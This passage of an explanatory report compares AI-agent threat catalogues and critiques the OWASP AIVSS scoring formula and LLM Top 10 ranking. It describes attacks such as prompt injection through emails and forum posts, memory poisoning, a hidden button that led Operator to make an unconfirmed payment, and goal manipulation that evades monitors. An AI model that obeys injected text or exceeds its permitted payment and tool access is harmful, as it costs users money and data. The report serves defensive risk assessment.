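| Knowledge base poisoning | False threat reports cause wrong classifications | Data operations | 3 × 3 × 1 | 9 |

The four disagreements about layers matter in practice because the researchers assign defences by layer. They recommend audit trails and policy enforcement for the security and compliance layer, but memory isolation and data cleaning for the data operations layer. A team worried about tainted plugins would get different advice depending on which of the two tables it used.

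The scores separate the threats less than their range of 9 to 27 suggests. Nine of the ten threats have High impact, so almost all of the order comes from likelihood and exploitability. To explain the formula, the researchers say that a score of 8 calls for moderate consideration and a score of 9 marks a high priority, which would make all ten threats high priorities. The formula also multiplies ordinal values, which is a doubtful step.

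The ratings are the researchers' own, and the paper gives no incident counts to support them. When rating each threat, the researchers also considered how far it spreads between layers, so that threats with a large effect on the architecture "would be correctly placed high in priority". They were therefore already partly ranking the threats when they chose the ratings, before multiplying them.

### What the two tests showed

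Zambare and colleagues tried two of the threats on their prototype. To test resource exhaustion, they replayed recorded traffic from a denial-of-service attack, which tries to overwhelm a system, at 10,000 packets a second in five rounds. The dashboard normally updated every seven or eight seconds, but during the attack the gap grew to about thirteen seconds. Elsewhere the paper reports a roughly 13-fold increase, which would make the gap more than a minute and a half, but a log printed in the paper shows updates roughly twelve seconds apart, which supports the shorter figure. An added delay of five or six seconds matters for a monitor, but it is weak evidence for the top impact rating, though a heavier flood might do much more harm.

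In the second test, the researchers added 20 false records of serious attacks to the agent's history file. With a valid or empty history, the tuning component chose a recording time of around 34 seconds. With the false records, it chose longer times, which produced very large files, used up memory and processing power (resource exhaustion), and slowed detection.

The second test is hard to reconcile with the ranking. The researchers classify it as knowledge base poisoning, which shares last place and has a Low rating for exploitability. Yet they conclude from the test that a "low-effort, high-impact attack is possible". If exploitability were High, the score would rise from 9 to 27, tying for first place. The test started with access to the file already in place, so it can't show how hard it would be for a real attacker to get that access. Difficulty at that step could justify the Low rating.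 The file also holds the agent's own history, so the result is at least as relevant to memory manipulation, which scores 12.

The paper marks both risks as "Validated". The tests show that two attacks affect one prototype running on a single machine. They do not show whether the ranking is correct, because they left out the other eight threats and did not measure how often an attack succeeds or whether the agent missed an intrusion.

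The list is also less specific to the system than its examples make it look, since most of the ten names would fit any agent. The researchers mention that some of the prototype's internal messages are unencrypted as one of its limitations, but they don't name this specific weakness in any of the ten threats.

### Lists for a kind of agent or component

A computer-use agent operates ordinary software by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. In *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025) describe seven classes of risk: deceptive screens, running an attacker's code, exposure of the agent's reasoning, skipped requests for human approval, indirect prompt injection, confusion between the agent's actions and the user's, and harmful or false content. The Microsoft team drew its evidence from attacks it staged itself, mainly against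 OpenAI's Operator, with similar attacks on other systems it does not name.

In one test, the researchers asked Operator to enter a blog and summarise the latest post. They had laid a button marked "Enter the blog" over a hidden form belonging to another site. When the agent clicked the button, it submitted the form and triggered a simulated payment from the user's logged-in account without asking for confirmation. This is hard to classify as goal hijacking, because the agent's goal never changed and it was wrong only about what the button did. The researchers partly blame the delay between the agent's screenshot and its click, during which a page can change. But in this test the hidden form was apparently there all along, so a fresh screenshot would not have helped.

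Another test began with a forum post that offered a harmless-looking tip. The agent followed the post's link, installed a browser-based text editor, and saved files in a folder the post named. Each step looked like normal work, but together they let the attacker run code inside the agent's container, the environment meant to confine it.

Jones and colleagues number their seven risks but don't rank them. They show which evidence supports each risk. Skipped approvals and indirect prompt injection each appear in two of the three case studies and in the additional evidence, while each of the other five rests on one of these sources. These counts shouldn't be turned into a ranking, because they depend on which attacks the team chose to stage. OpenAI has also added mitigations since the team reported the flaws.

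Some lists cover a single component. OWASP has a Top 10 for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which it has released as a beta version for feedback. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent. The ten entries are:

1. exposed passwords and access tokens
2. permissions that grow over time
3. poisoned tools
4. supply chain attacks
5. command injection
6. prompt injection through content that the agent reads
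7. weak checks on identity and access
8. missing logs
9. "shadow" servers that staff set up without approval
10. context that leaks from one task or user to another

A list limited to MCP has room for risks that the agentic Top 10 leaves out. It has separate entries for missing logs and for shadow servers, which a developer might set up for an experiment with default passwords and then forget. The entries are numbered, but the project page gives no method for the order and refers only in general terms to real-world threats, research findings and industry feedback. Prompt injection is sixth on this list, while goal hijacking, the most similar entry on the agentic list, is first. Without a method for the order, readers can't use that difference to judge how dangerous prompt injection is for MCP.

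OWASP's list for non-human identities, the accounts and keys that programs use to log in to other programs, has stated criteria. The Cloud Security Alliance explains three of them. Exploitability assumes that the weakness is present and that the attacker has the necessary skill, impact is the worst damage that could result, and prevalence is how often the weakness occurs. The Hacker News' *OWASP NHI Top 10* (2025) adds detectability. Improper offboarding ranks first, followed by leaked secrets and vulnerable third-party identities, according to an unofficial Japanese translation, *OWASP Non-Human Identities Top 10 ja*. Improper offboarding means leaving an account or key active after its purpose has ended, as would happen if the shop retired its refund agent but forgot to cancel the payment key.

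### Lists for a sector

For finance, the most detailed catalogue comes from the Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS), an industry group whose members include Citi, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, as Banking Dive reports. A sub-group of members wrote the first full version, which has 34 risks and mitigations and mappings to US banking guidance and the EU AI Act, among others (Eberhardt, 2025, *AI Governance Framework v1 Released*). Five months later, FINOS (2025) announced six more pairs of risks and mitigations specifically for agents. The new risks include compromised MCP servers, poisoned agent memory and misplaced trust between agents.

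The current catalogue, FINOS (2026), groups risks as operational, security or regulatory and leaves each institution to decide which matter most for its use. One of its scenarios closely resembles the refund agent's poisoned email, but the attacker changes the recipient of a legitimate payment. In FINOS's *Agent Action Authorization Bypass*, an agent meant to answer customers' questions finds that it can also reach the payment system, and begins to make transfers after misreading a request or following an injected one. Removing the agent's access to payments would prevent both kinds of transfer, but only filtering incoming messages would leave the bank exposed to those caused by misreading.

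A list for one sector differs most clearly from a general list in what counts as harm. An agent that approves a loan without the required income check has harmed the bank even if the borrower repays, because the bank has broken lending rules. FINOS also includes failures that need no attacker, such as a loan summary that invents a past bankruptcy, or a model update that changes an agent's behaviour without notice. OWASP's lists for agents concentrate on security and would mostly leave these out.

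The catalogue's evidence is largely research papers, other frameworks and invented scenarios. FINOS illustrates prompt injection with a real event, in which the chatbot of the parcel company DPD gave customers offensive replies. The example is a fair illustration of the mechanism, but it did not involve a financial loss at a bank.

For industrial control, NSA (2025) announced joint guidance in December 2025 on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical processes such as water treatment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) carries the names of nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers AI in general, not only agents. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on principles for the secure integration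 of artificial intelligence*, it has four principles: understand AI, consider its use in the operational setting, establish governance, and embed safety and security in the systems.

The guidance's introduction names two risks that a shop would be unlikely to consider. One is drift, in which an AI model of an industrial process gradually stops matching the process. A model that learned how a plant behaved with new pumps may give bad advice once the pumps have worn, even without an attacker. The other is that AI may bypass a safety process. The agencies want operators to keep essential services available and reliable, so even a protective measure can be harmful if it stops the plant. If a shop cuts off a suspicious refund agent, refunds are delayed by an afternoon, but an operator can't always shut off a water plant's controller.

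### Tailoring a list for the refund agent

The shop has no catalogue of its own, but it can follow FINOS's eight-step method for narrowing one, *A heuristic approach to identifying GenAI risks*. The assessor defines the use and the people it affects, identifies the data, examines the model and technical setup, considers the consequences of the output, checks the relevant laws, and looks at how the system could be attacked or fail. The last two steps are to review existing safeguards and document the decision. Security comes sixth, which makes sense because an assessor needs to know where the money and data go to tell which attacks matter.

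For the refund agent, the first five steps are quick. It deals with the public. It holds names, addresses and order histories, so privacy law applies. We assume it runs on another company's model and pays that company by usage. Its output is a payment rather than advice that someone might ignore. Applying the sixth step to OWASP's lists gives six threats, in no order of importance.

| Threat | Who can start it | What the shop can undo | General entry |
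|---|---|---|---|
| An email redirects a refund to another bank account | Anybody | Rarely anything | Goal Hijack; Tool Misuse; Human–Agent Trust Exploitation |
| An email makes the agent send out customer records | Anybody | Nothing | Goal Hijack; Tool Misuse |
| An email plants a false refund rule in memory | Anybody | The rule, but rarely the payments | Memory and Context Poisoning |
| A thief uses the agent's payment key, perhaps taken through a tainted plugin | A thief or a dishonest supplier | The key, but rarely the payments | Identity and Privilege Abuse; Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |
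| A flood of junk email runs up the bill for the model | Anybody | Nothing, but each flood costs little | Resource overload (longer taxonomy only) |
| The agent refunds the same order twice | A customer, honest or not | Often the payment, since the shop knows the customer | None |

Three of OWASP's ten categories do not apply, because the agent has no tool that runs code and there are no other agents to forge messages to it or pass its errors along. Rogue Agents also has no row, though for a weaker reason. A firm limit on payments would cap the financial damage whatever made the agent misbehave, but it would not stop the agent from leaking records, so an owner worried about leaks might want to add a row.

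Goal Hijack and Tool Misuse both cover the same emails, so the table separates those emails by whether the shop loses money or records, which leave through different tools and need different fixes. The table groups Human–Agent Trust Exploitation with the redirected refund because the same fix works for both. Even if the agent's confident summary persuaded the manager who approves large refunds, a payment tool that could refund only the original card would keep the money from the attacker.

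The double refund is new. The agent's standing instruction doesn't limit it to one refund per order. A customer who hears nothing for two days may write again, and an agent that doesn't check for an earlier refund will pay twice unless the payment service blocks the second payment. Nobody has injected an instruction, and every tool has worked as it should. There is no reason for a list of attacks on agents to include this, and the owner would find it only by reading the instruction with the shop's business in mind.

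Checking that a refund goes to the right card is the best repair against redirected refunds, but it doesn't stop a second refund to the same card. If only the agent's payment tool makes this check, a thief with the key can bypass the tool and send money to a new account. The thief can't do that if the payment service makes the check.

The list applies only to the agent as it is now. If the shop lets it open courier websites to check deliveries, hidden buttons like the one that fooled Operator become a seventh threat. Forged messages and cascading failures return to the list if a second agent starts to handle suppliers.

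### The price of a close fit

A narrower list usually has fewer incidents behind it, which makes rare threats very hard to rank. Suppose ten shops have run the same kind of refund agent for a year and none has leaked its customer database. If leaks occur independently at a steady rate, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per agent per year, or one leak every three to four years, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate higher than the owner's guess of once a century would take about 300 agent-years without a leak.

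They could reach that number sooner by also counting agents at banks and airlines, but that would work only if those agents leak about as often as a shop's agent does. This is doubtful, which is why the domain list exists.

A narrow list can still have plenty of evidence behind it, though. The NHI Mgmt Group, an industry group, reported on more than 150 breaches that affected non-human identities, including AI agents. Companies used keys and service accounts long before they had agents, so this list can draw on experience with ordinary software. There is much less experience with deceptive screens for computer-use agents. A shop could reasonably trust estimates for a stolen payment key more than estimates for hidden buttons, even if both threats had the same score.

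Lists made for different sectors are also hard to compare. Resource exhaustion has the highest possible score for the network monitor, while the flood of junk email causes the smallest yearly loss on the shop owner's list. Both rankings may be right, because a late alert defeats the purpose of a monitor, while a late refund is a nuisance. But an insurer that covers both companies can't compare the monitor's score of 27 with the shop's yearly loss of $5,000. It couldn't safely compare two scores of 27 either if one company used "High impact" to mean a delayed dashboard and the other used it to mean a ruined business.

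Banks face a version of this problem even within one sector. In comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, FINOS argued that turning general principles into custom controls creates "duplicated costs and non-comparable assurance". It proposes a shared library of controls that software can read. The shop can do something similar on a small scale by keeping the general entry beside each local threat, as in the last column of its table. Another company could then find the matching threat on its own list, but it would still have to estimate the likelihood and loss itself.

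## How does the OWASP scoring system turn a finding into a number?

AIVSS scores weaknesses in all kinds of agent on a common scale, so the scores for the refund agent and a water plant's controller at least come from the same calculation. According to *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025), a short news summary, version 1.0 was due in 2026. As of early October 2026, version 0.8 from March still appears to be the latest.

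### The formula

The assessor starts with the CVSS base score of a weakness, then gives each of ten characteristics of the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds them up. The assessor also chooses a threat multiplier, which reflects how far attackers have got with the weakness, and a mitigation factor, which reflects the defences in place. OWASP combines them in two steps:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of the ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

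score = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The first bracket is the room left between the CVSS score and the top of the scale. The factors determine how much of that room the agent's characteristics fill. If the mitigation factor is 1, the formula can be rearranged:

10 − score = (10 − CVSS) × (1 − threat multiplier × sum ÷ 10)

The agent's characteristics therefore shrink the gap between the CVSS score and 10 by a fixed percentage. With the default threat multiplier of 0.97 and a factor sum of 5, the gap shrinks by 48.5%. A CVSS score of 8.0 becomes 9.0, and a score of 2.0 becomes 5.9.

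The formula adds most to the scores of the mildest flaws, because they start furthest from the maximum score. In the example, the flaw that started at 2.0 gains four times as much as the one that started at 8.0. OWASP calls agent characteristics "force multipliers", but a true multiplier would add most to the scores of the worst flaws.

### Ten questions about the agent

The table paraphrases OWASP's rubric. The last column shows one plausible way to score the refund agent when the email plants a false refund rule in its memory.

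| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A human approves every action | Acts alone only in test environments or on non-critical tasks | Acts alone in live or critical systems | 1 |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can read and write, within tight restrictions | Broad, powerful tools, such as cloud administration | 0.5 |
| Language | Accepts only structured inputs | Uses ordinary language to look things up | Ordinary language directly drives plans and tool calls | 1 |
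| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as a user's location | Broad signals drive its decisions | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Follows fixed rules | Varies within strict limits | Varies widely, with weak limits | 1 |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | No memory | Remembers within a session | Remembers across sessions | 1 |
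| Identity | One fixed account | Limited changes of role | Takes on roles freely | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Belongs to a complex group | 0 |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 0 |

The sum is 5.5, but another assessor could reasonably reach 6. The payment tool does only one thing, which supports a score of 0.5 for Tools, but it also accepts any bank account, so calling its restrictions "tight" is generous.

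In its version 0.5 document, OWASP says it chose a three-point scale to make assessments repeatable and less ambiguous. The formula weights all ten factors equally and doesn't use OWASP's published table of the factors that matter most for each risk. Long-term memory therefore adds as much to the score for a compromised software library as to the score for an attack on memory itself.

The theft of a single payment and the planted refund rule, which get the same CVSS score, also get the same or nearly the same score under AIVSS. Suppose both start from a CVSS score of 9.0. If the assessor gives the single payment 0 for Persistence because it doesn't need memory, that attack scores 9.4 and the planted rule scores 9.5. Both are Critical, so the gap doesn't change their priority. If the assessor scores the agent's memory regardless of the attack, the two scores are identical.

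### The threat multiplier and the mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the weakness, 0.97 if working attack code or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the attack is only theoretical. OWASP sets the default at 0.97 for two reasons. Many attacks on agents are written in ordinary language, so an attacker can copy a published one without adapting any code. Attackers also increasingly use agents to turn a description of a weakness into a working attack.

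These are good reasons for putting the first two values close together, but they don't explain why the third is so much lower. OWASP had suggested 0.91 for it in version 0.5. An attacker may have found a weakness even if nobody has reported it.

The mitigation factor is 1.00 for absent or ineffective defences, 0.83 for incomplete or untested defences, and 0.67 for defences that the operator has validated and can enforce consistently. The default is 1.00 because, in OWASP's view, defences for agents are often incomplete or easy to bypass, and assessors should show that they work before giving credit for them. OWASP sets a provisional lower limit of 0.67 because even validated defences can't cover everything an agent might do. It gives no separate reason for 0.83, which is about halfway between the other two values.

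Some defences can count twice. If a manager approves every refund, Autonomy falls from 1 to 0, and the assessor may also enter the approval as a mitigation.

### Two of OWASP's examples

In OWASP's example of tool misuse, an attacker gives malicious instructions to an agent on the public internet. The agent then uses internal code-generation tools to infect the company's systems. The CVSS score is 9.4. Eight factors get 1, and the other two, Persistence and Self-modification, get 0.5 each, for a sum of 9.0. Like the other examples, this one uses a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation.

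uplift = (10 − 9.4) × 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.52

score = 9.4 + 0.52 = 9.92, which rounds to 9.9

In the goal manipulation example, an attacker gradually shifts an online assistant's goal so that it gives inaccurate answers without alerting the systems that monitor its behaviour. The CVSS score is only 2.1. Language, Context, Non-determinism, Opacity, Persistence and Self-modification each get 1, Autonomy gets 0.5 and the other three factors get 0, for a sum of 6.5.

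uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

score = 2.1 + 4.98 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1

The flaw is rated Low under CVSS but High under AIVSS, where about 70% of the final score comes from the agent's characteristics. The CVSS score of 2.1 is debatable. In version 0.5, OWASP noted that assessors could adjust the rating for attack complexity, since simple manipulations sometimes work, and the rating for user interaction, since an injected instruction can arrive in material that the agent reads. Either change would raise the CVSS score.

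### Ten scores, two ranks

OWASP works through one scenario for each of its ten core risks.

| Core risk | CVSS | Factor sum | Uplift | AIVSS | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and multi-agent exploitation | 9.4 | 9.5 | 0.6 | 10.0 | Critical |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 0.5 | 9.9 | Critical |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 9.7 | Critical |
| Supply chain and dependency risk | 9.3 | 6.5 | 0.4 | 9.7 | Critical |
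| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 9.4 | Critical |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 1.9 | 9.3 | Critical |
| Insecure interaction with critical systems | 6.9 | 7.5 | 2.3 | 9.2 | Critical |
| Memory and context manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 3.1 | 8.9 | High |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 8.3 | High |
| Goal and instruction manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 7.1 | High |

If users follow OWASP's advice not to rank findings within a severity band, the table has only two ranks, with seven risks tied for first and three tied for eighth. A company that could work on three risks this year would learn only that it should choose them from the first seven.

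The CVSS scores for the same ten scenarios had covered all four bands, with goal manipulation the only one outside Critical, High and Medium. So on these examples, AIVSS separates the risks less clearly than the CVSS scores it starts from.

In OWASP's own examples, amplification barely changes the order that CVSS gives, although OWASP says it "can significantly reshuffle" that order. Cascading failures move above impersonation, access control ties with supply chain risk after rounding, and tool misuse and orchestration are no longer tied. The other threats stay in the same order.

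AIVSS may not change the ranking of findings within a single agent. If the assessor scores the ten factors once for the agent and uses the same two multipliers throughout, a finding with a higher CVSS score always gets an AIVSS score at least as high. The shop's findings would then keep their CVSS order, with larger numbers. AIVSS can change the order only when the factors differ between attacks or agents, or when the findings differ in threat maturity or mitigation.

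### How sensitive is the score?

The following results are fresh calculations with OWASP's formula, not figures that OWASP has published. Unless stated otherwise, they use its default multipliers.

Half a point on one factor changes the score by 0.0485 × (10 − CVSS). For tool misuse, the change is about 0.03, which is negligible. For goal manipulation it is 0.38, so if an assessor scores any one factor half a point lower, the score falls from 7.1 to 6.7 and the band from High to Medium. Half a point more on one factor raises memory manipulation from 8.9 to 9.1, which makes it Critical.

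The next table shows the smallest factor sum that lifts a flaw into each of the top two bands.

| CVSS score | Sum needed for High | Sum needed for Critical |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| 2.0 | 6.5 | 9.0 |
| 4.0 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| 6.0 | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| 8.0 | Already High | 5.0 |

The refund agent's sum of 5.5 raises every weakness that CVSS rates Medium to High. The designers may have intended this, but it leaves the shop's owner with fewer distinctions between repairs.

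The strangest result is in the first row, where AIVSS raises a CVSS score of 0 to 9.7, which is Critical, if every factor is 1. CVSS gives a 0 to a finding that has no impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability anywhere. A sensible assessor would not score a harmless finding, and OWASP could fix the problem with a rule that zero stays zero. But the result shows that the formula treats an agent's characteristics as dangerous in themselves. OWASP says they amplify an existing flaw, so they should add nothing to the score when the flaw does no harm.

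The threat multiplier affects the scores of mild flaws most, because it applies only to the uplift. Goal manipulation scores 7.2 if attackers are already using it, 7.1 if working attack code exists, and 4.7 if the attack is theoretical. Tool misuse scores 9.7 even if the attack is theoretical.

The mitigation factor has a much larger effect because it multiplies the whole score. No score can exceed 10 before mitigation, so Strong mitigation limits every finding to 6.7, below the High band, and Partial mitigation limits it to 8.3, below Critical. Mitigation can therefore take the result well below the CVSS score, which OWASP describes as the "baseline risk floor". With Strong mitigation, every flaw with a CVSS score above 6.7 ends below that score. Tool misuse, for example, has a CVSS score of 9.4 but ends at 6.6.

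Defences should affect the score, so it can reasonably fall below the CVSS base. But the limit becomes a problem if a company blocks releases that score above 7.0. Any agent would pass if the assessor rated the defences for every finding as Strong, no matter what the agent controlled or how bad the worst outcome could be. The release decision would then depend only on the defence rating, which might come from someone who wants the release to go ahead.

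### Do the published values follow the rubric?

Some of OWASP's factor values seem inconsistent with its definitions. OWASP gives goal manipulation a 1 for Self-modification because the assistant updates its goal during the conversation. But the rubric reserves 1 for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code. An agent that can change only its prompts or settings gets 0.5, which seems closer to this case. Using 0.5 would lower the risk from High to Medium.

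The Autonomy value in the same example is also questionable, and may be too low. OWASP sets it at 0.5 because the attacker has to keep talking to the agent. But the factor is supposed to measure whether a human must approve the agent's actions, and an attacker's messages are not approval. If Autonomy were 1 and Self-modification 0.5, the two changes would cancel out, leaving the sum at 6.5 and the score at 7.1. The published score may therefore be right, but the explanations beside the factors don't establish that.

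Two values in the water treatment example seem too high. The agent gets 1 for Multi-agent because it coordinates with physical infrastructure, but pumps are not agents, and the rubric reserves 1 for complex groups. It also gets 1 for Self-modification because it overrides its safety configuration, but this is a change of settings, so 0.5 fits better. If both values were 0.5, the score would drop from 9.2 to 8.9, and the risk would no longer be Critical.

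In other examples, OWASP seems to have matched a factor's name to a feature of the attack. Persistence is meant to measure the agent's memory, but the untraceability example gets half a point for it because gaps in the logs persist until somebody fixes the defect. The supply chain example gets 1 for Non-determinism because a hidden backdoor may activate unpredictably, although the factor is about variation in the agent's behaviour.

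In the impersonation example, OWASP scores the attacker's agent. The attacker uses a deepfake to extort a chief executive, and OWASP gives the deepfake agent 1 each for autonomy, tools and changes of identity. The victim's company can't reduce those factors because it doesn't run the agent.

These cases arise partly because the method is ambiguous. The rubric is based on what the agent can do, but OWASP describes the uplift as specific to a vulnerability and often scores only what matters in the scenario. The goal manipulation example gets 0 for Tools because no tool is "relevant" to it. Version 0.5 described the same scenario as including poor tool calls, so the assistant in that version had tools. An assessor who scored the assistant itself would have to give it at least 0.5 for Tools if it could use them to change anything.

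### What changed since version 0.5?

TrustThink's *AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* (2025) dates version 0.5 to 30 July 2025. In that version, OWASP averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum:

score = (CVSS + factor sum) ÷ 2 × threat multiplier

OWASP said it chose a simple average to treat the flaw and its setting as equally important. It also argued that the average was transparent, stayed between 0 and 10, and distinguished more finely between risks.

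The average pulled the score far below CVSS when an agent had few of the ten characteristics. In the supply chain example, a compromised library takes over the whole machine, which scores 9.3 under CVSS. The factor sum was only 1.0, so the AIVSS score was 5.0, or Medium. A complete takeover is just as severe when the agent is simple, but OWASP said that AIVSS "correctly moderates" the CVSS score because the agent's abilities did little to amplify the attack. Version 0.8 fixes this flaw, since the uplift can't be negative.

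All ten scores rose between the versions, partly because of the new formula and partly because OWASP changed the inputs. The third column below separates the two effects by applying the new formula to the old inputs.

| Core risk | Version 0.5 | Old inputs, new formula (own calculation) | Version 0.8 | Factor sum, old to new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 8.7 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 8.5 to 9.0 |
| Access control | 7.6 | 9.6 | 9.7 | 7.0 to 8.0 |
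| Orchestration | 7.2 | 9.4 | 10.0 | 6.5 to 9.5 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.4 | 7.5 to 8.0 |
| Impersonation | 6.3 | 8.8 | 9.3 | 5.5 to 7.5 |
| Critical systems | 5.8 | 8.4 | 9.2 | 5.0 to 7.5 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.7 | 8.2 | 8.9 | 6.0 to 7.5 |
| Supply chain | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.7 | 1.0 to 6.5 |
| Untraceability | 4.8 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 4.5 to 6.5 |
| Goal manipulation | 3.0 | 5.2 | 7.1 | 4.0 to 6.5 |

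Version 0.5 rated four risks High, five Medium and one Low. The new formula alone would have made five of the ten Critical, four High and one Medium. The changed inputs then raised the impersonation and critical systems risks to Critical, and the goal manipulation risk to High.

For most risks, the new formula accounts for more of the rise than the new inputs do. Memory manipulation, for example, gained 2.5 points from the formula and 0.7 from its inputs. But the split depends on which change comes first. If the new inputs go into the old formula before the formula changes, they account for most of the rise for orchestration and supply chain risk.

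Between the two versions, OWASP raised all ten factor sums but changed only one CVSS score, from 8.3 to 9.4 for orchestration. The supply chain sum rose from 1.0 to 6.5, even though the attack was the same, because OWASP scored Non-determinism, Opacity, Identity and Multi-agent at 1 instead of 0 and raised three other factors by half a point each. OWASP also replaced one of the ten factors, Goal-Driven Planning, with Language, but this didn't affect the supply chain sum because the example scores 0 on both.

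The old inputs also contain errors. In seven of the ten examples, the factor values OWASP lists don't add up to the sum it prints. The values for tool misuse add up to 7.0, but the printed sum is 8.5. The other six sums are half a point too high. With correct addition, tool misuse would have scored 8.0 instead of 8.7, and orchestration and cascading failures would both have been Medium instead of High. These errors don't affect the bands in the third column of the table, and the sums in version 0.8 are correct.

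When OWASP introduced the old scores, it said it had "adjusted" the factor sums "to align with the specified risk ranking". Raising a total without changing the values behind it would produce errors like these, though they could also be ordinary mistakes. Either way, the old scores aren't independent support for the ranking, because OWASP fitted them to it.

The averaging formula remains in use. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of the Agent Payments Protocol published in August, applies version 0.5 to 48 threats and rates eight of them High. It gives one threat with a CVSS score of 8.9 a final score of 6.3, which implies a factor sum of 4.0. With the same inputs, version 0.8 gives 9.3, which moves the threat from Medium to Critical. An AIVSS score therefore means little without its version number. A company that blocked releases scoring above 7.0 would stop four of OWASP's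 ten examples under version 0.5 and all ten under version 0.8.

### Patch the flaw or constrain the agent?

When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, as in goal manipulation, OWASP attributes the risk mainly to how the company has set up the agent. It recommends giving the agent less autonomy, fewer tools, a shorter memory or more human oversight, and warns that patching the flaw alone will not reduce the score much.

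If a patch made the goal manipulation flaw harmless, its CVSS score would fall from 2.1 to 0, but its AIVSS score would fall only from 7.1 to 6.3. Taking one full point off a single factor would have the same effect, but this comparison is misleading because a harmless flaw should not score 6.3 in the first place.

A better reason for OWASP's advice, which doesn't depend on the formula, is that prompt injection has no complete patch. If the shop blocks the wording of one malicious email, the attacker can try another. A limit on how much the agent may pay, and to whom, reduces the loss whichever wording gets through.

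The advice becomes risky if users apply it in reverse and take a small uplift to mean that the agent's powers hardly matter. Tool misuse has an uplift of only 0.5, but its factor sum is 9.0, the second highest of the ten. The uplift is small because the CVSS score is already 9.4 out of 10. Even if every factor fell to 0, the total would still be 9.4 unless the assessor also revised the CVSS vector. In practice the assessor would have to revise it, because an agent without access to internal tools could not infect internal systems.

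OWASP tells assessors to check the individual factors as well as the final score, which is essential for severe flaws. The refund agent's uplift is only about half a point, but the best way to stop its redirected refunds is still a constraint, the card check in the payment service.

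## How do votes and incident counts decide a top ten?

AIVSS scores one weakness at a time, while a top ten compares whole categories of threat. OWASP used to rank those categories by a vote among practitioners. The August 2026 edition of its Top 10 for Large Language Model (LLM) Applications also draws on records of real events (OWASP, 2026). This list covers models used as a component of an application and is separate from the agentic Top 10 of December 2025. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that the project leads refer readers to the agentic list once a model has tools, a memory that lasts between sessions, and effects on other systems. The refund agent has all three, but its model also reads strangers' text, so its owner needs both lists.

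In the new edition, the vote carries 75% of the weight and the records carry 25%.

### What the 6,639 records are

The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and one database of harm caused by AI. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, told the software security company ReversingLabs that the project then built classifiers to read them. The classifiers found 6,639 records with enough detail to sort into categories.

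OWASP calls the 6,639 records incidents, but the term fits some of them only loosely. Entries in harm databases describe things that happened, while entries in vulnerability databases describe product flaws, which the maker may have fixed before any attacker used them. When OWASP (2026) announced the list in September, it mentioned "thousands of real-world AI security incidents" but did not say how many were of each kind.

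The press reports don't name the databases either. A public dataset, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, is almost the same size as OWASP's set of records, with 7,725 entries, and mixes real events with research findings. Its PyPI page, *genai incidents*, lists sources that include NVD and several collections of AI incidents. The similar size suggests that the two may be connected but doesn't establish it, and OWASP's records came from only one AI-harm database.

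The classifiers set aside 1,075 records, or 14%, for lack of detail. This could affect the order if some categories tend to produce shorter records than others. The classifiers may also have put records in the wrong category. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study of that problem in a different collection. The study compares a language model's labels with the consensus of human experts on ten reports. With so few reports, the model's true error rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level, even if it matched the experts on all ten.

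Some records also fit several categories equally well. According to DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), OWASP arranges its ten risks in three rings. The outer ring contains the ways an attack gets in, such as prompt injection. The middle ring contains weaknesses that pass an attack on or amplify it, such as excessive agency (more functions, permissions or freedom than a system needs). The centre contains the results, such as the disclosure of sensitive information. If an email makes the refund agent send out the customer database, the incident belongs in all three rings. A classifier may well file it under the result, because public reports of leaks often describe what got out but not how the attacker got in.

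### What moved, and why

| Risk | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive Agency | 6 | 3 |
| Supply Chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded Consumption | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden Context Exposure (formerly System Prompt Leakage) | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | 9 |
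| Improper Output Handling | 5 | 10 |

Only Excessive Agency, Unbounded Consumption, Misinformation and Improper Output Handling moved relative to the other risks. The remaining six are in the same order as in 2025.

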